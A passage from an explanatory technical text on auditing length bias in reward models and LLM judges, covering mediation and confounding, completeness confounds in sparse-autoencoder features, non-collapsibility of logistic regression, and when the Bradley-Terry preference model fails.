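An auditor can also use the formula to calculate how far off a result could be. If the apparent excess is 0.05, the correlation is plausibly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward model's quality weight is 0 to 0.5 below the human weight, the true excess lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Reporting this range is more informative than reporting 0.05 with a narrow confidence interval.

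### Length as the route to completeness

In the cases so far, quality and length were merely correlated, but the extra text can also be what improves an answer, as when a writer adds a missing step to a proof.

Suppose one standard deviation of extra length raises completeness by 0.6, and the reward model adds 0.8 points per unit of completeness and 0.1 per standard deviation of length itself. A regression on length alone gives a length coefficient of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, and adding completeness to the regression lowers it to 0.1. Completeness is a mediator, meaning that part of the effect of length passes through it. The 0.58 is the total effect of writing more in the usual way, and the 0.1 is the direct effect of length. The direct effect is closer to length bias, as long as 0.8 points is the right reward for a unit of completeness.

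A regression can't distinguish this situation from confounding. If well-informed writers produced answers that were both longer and more complete, the two coefficients could be the same, but asking a given writer for more words would raise the score by only 0.1. Adding controls also shrank the bold coefficient in the French votes, which would fit either explanation.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide quality into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and tends to grow with length. They assume that quality is the sum of the two.

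Hu and colleagues used the AlpacaEval instructions, with GPT-4 as both the baseline chatbot and the judge. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%, so the judge evidently did not reward extra words regardless of content. Asking GPT-4 for detail raised the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered it. However, these tests don't show that desirability and information mass simply add up. Splitting quality this way also leaves the difference between informative and useful answers unclear, because entropy measures only how much information an answer contains. Answers full of broad, unrelated details had about as much information mass as ordinary answers but lost far more often, which Hu and colleagues attribute to low desirability.

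They also compared the judge with human voters. The table shows the win rates of GPT-4's answers under three instructions. "Length-controlled" is the regression adjustment by Dubois and colleagues. "Length-matched" means GPT-4 wrote a new baseline answer in the same 200-word range as the answer under test.

| Instruction | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched | Judge, length-matched |
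|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled rate because it differs from the human rate by up to 24 points. But the human rate includes the benefit of any useful content in the longer answers, while the length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal length. The length-matched human votes are a fairer comparison, although they involve different baseline answers. Against these votes, the errors of the length-controlled rate fall from 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3 points to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5. Much of the original disagreement therefore comes from comparing a total effect with an estimate at equal length.

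Ten reward models all gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest. Hu and colleagues interpret this as length bias, but people's preferences followed the same order.

Removing the whole association between length and reward can also remove the part mediated by quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing the correlation lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Fein and colleagues set a narrower target. They use mathematics answers of known correctness and count only the score differences that length causes when correctness is fixed.

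### Complete solutions and good reasoning

Completeness can also be mistaken for good reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal features of a language model that distinguish good reasoning from bad. They took solutions that a reinforcement-learning run had scored from −1 to 3, and labelled 1,000 with scores of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with scores of at most 0.5 as bad. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations for these texts.

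The features that best distinguished the two groups separated them with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. This score overstates the separation because the researchers chose the features for their ability to separate these same texts. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Features from a general-purpose autoencoder not trained on the scored solutions showed almost no separation, even when selected in a similar way.

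The groups also differed in ways that anyone could see without an autoencoder:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 1,211 words | 453 words |
| Final answer in a box | 99% | 69% |
| Reasoning section properly closed | 100% | 83% |

A classifier given only these three properties had an AUC of 0.70, and one given only length had 0.60. A simple classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.84, or 0.75 on held-out text. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the labels mostly separated complete solutions from incomplete ones rather than good reasoning from bad.

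The controls show that the high silhouette score is poor evidence of reasoning features, but they don't establish how much of the separation comes from completeness. The 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20, and the results come from single runs. The word-based classifier stayed at 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and the words that mark a final answer, so it was also using other differences in vocabulary.

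Completeness is hard to classify as either a surface feature or part of quality. A solution may lack a final answer because its reasoning failed, or because it ran out of space even though the reasoning was sound. Controlling for completeness would remove some real differences in reasoning in the first case and correct an error in the second. One could instead compare only solutions with a boxed answer, which leaves about 990 good and 690 bad ones. If the features still separated the good solutions from the bad, completeness could not be the explanation.

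### Coefficients that change without confounding

In logistic regression, adding a control can change the length coefficient even when the control and length are uncorrelated, so an auditor can't infer a correlation from the change alone. In the earlier example, where an unmeasured quality was unrelated to length, the length coefficient was 0.17 per 100 words instead of 0.4. Adding that quality to the regression would raise the coefficient to 0.4, even though the quality was not a confounder.

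When paired responses differ greatly in quality, a logistic regression that leaves quality out gives a small coefficient for length. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It happens because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Large quality differences push most pairs towards the ends, where extra length has little effect on the probability of winning, and the coefficient reflects only the average of these small effects.

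Liu and colleagues derive the size of this effect for judges that prefer whichever response appears first. Let D be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good responses, minus the probability that it picks the second. If the analyst ignores position, the quality coefficient shrinks by a factor of about 1 − D² when quality differences are small. A judge that picks the first response 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its quality coefficient falls to 36% of the true value. Showing every pair in both orders stops the position preference from favouring either response, but it doesn't prevent this shrinkage. The same formula works for the length example, where unmeasured quality shifted the margin by 2 points either way. There D is 0.76, so the coefficient of 0.4 shrinks to 0.4 × (1 − 0.76²) = 0.17.

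The prediction agreed closely with real judgments. Liu and colleagues estimated the position preferences of language-model judges on one set of questions and their sensitivity to quality on another. Including position in the regression raised the estimated sensitivity for 14 of 15 judges. For Llama-4-Scout, it rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Across the judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.99.

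In a length audit, the change in a coefficient is therefore an unreliable measure of confounding. Adding a quality rating may lower the length coefficient by removing confounding and raise it through non-collapsibility, and the two changes may cancel. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing average win probabilities. In the length example, a response with 100 extra words wins about 54% of the time on average, whether or not the regression includes quality. Least squares on reward margins also avoids the problem, because adding an uncorrelated feature to a linear regression leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

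### When the Bradley-Terry model does not hold

Pukdee and colleagues prove when the Bradley-Terry model can describe people's choices exactly and what training finds when it can't.

One sufficient condition is that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate sources and neither influences the other. The model then holds, and the score of a response is

log( probability among chosen responses / probability among rejected responses ).

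This result does not protect against confounding. Suppose 40% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones contain a list, and lists are unrelated to everything else that distinguishes the two groups. A response with a list then scores log(0.4 / 0.2) − log(0.6 / 0.8), or 0.98 points, more than an otherwise similar response without one. The model fits the data perfectly, but it gives the response these points even if lists are only a habit of the chatbot that wrote most of the chosen responses.

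When no set of scores can reproduce the choices, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the training loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the true and predicted choice probabilities, over the pairs in the data. More frequent pairs get more weight, so the learned scores depend on which responses the developer chose to compare.

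A cycle shows how large this dependence can be. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best approximation gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the A–B pair is eight times as common as each of the others, the best approximation predicts that A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C only 40% of the time, so the reward model ranks C above B even though people still prefer B to C.

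More data doesn't solve this problem. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model held, and 6.6 points when it did not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so stable scores are not evidence that the model describes people's choices correctly.

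Feature coefficients have the same weakness because a regression on a few features is an even more restricted approximation. If readers reward length up to a point and then penalise it, the best-fitting single coefficient for length depends on how many pairs fall on each side of that point.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may also fail when a developer creates each chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then clearly not independent. Independence is sufficient for the model but not necessary, so a lack of it doesn't prove that the model fails. The concern applies to training on edited pairs. An auditor can score an edited pair and subtract one score from the other without assuming that the model holds.
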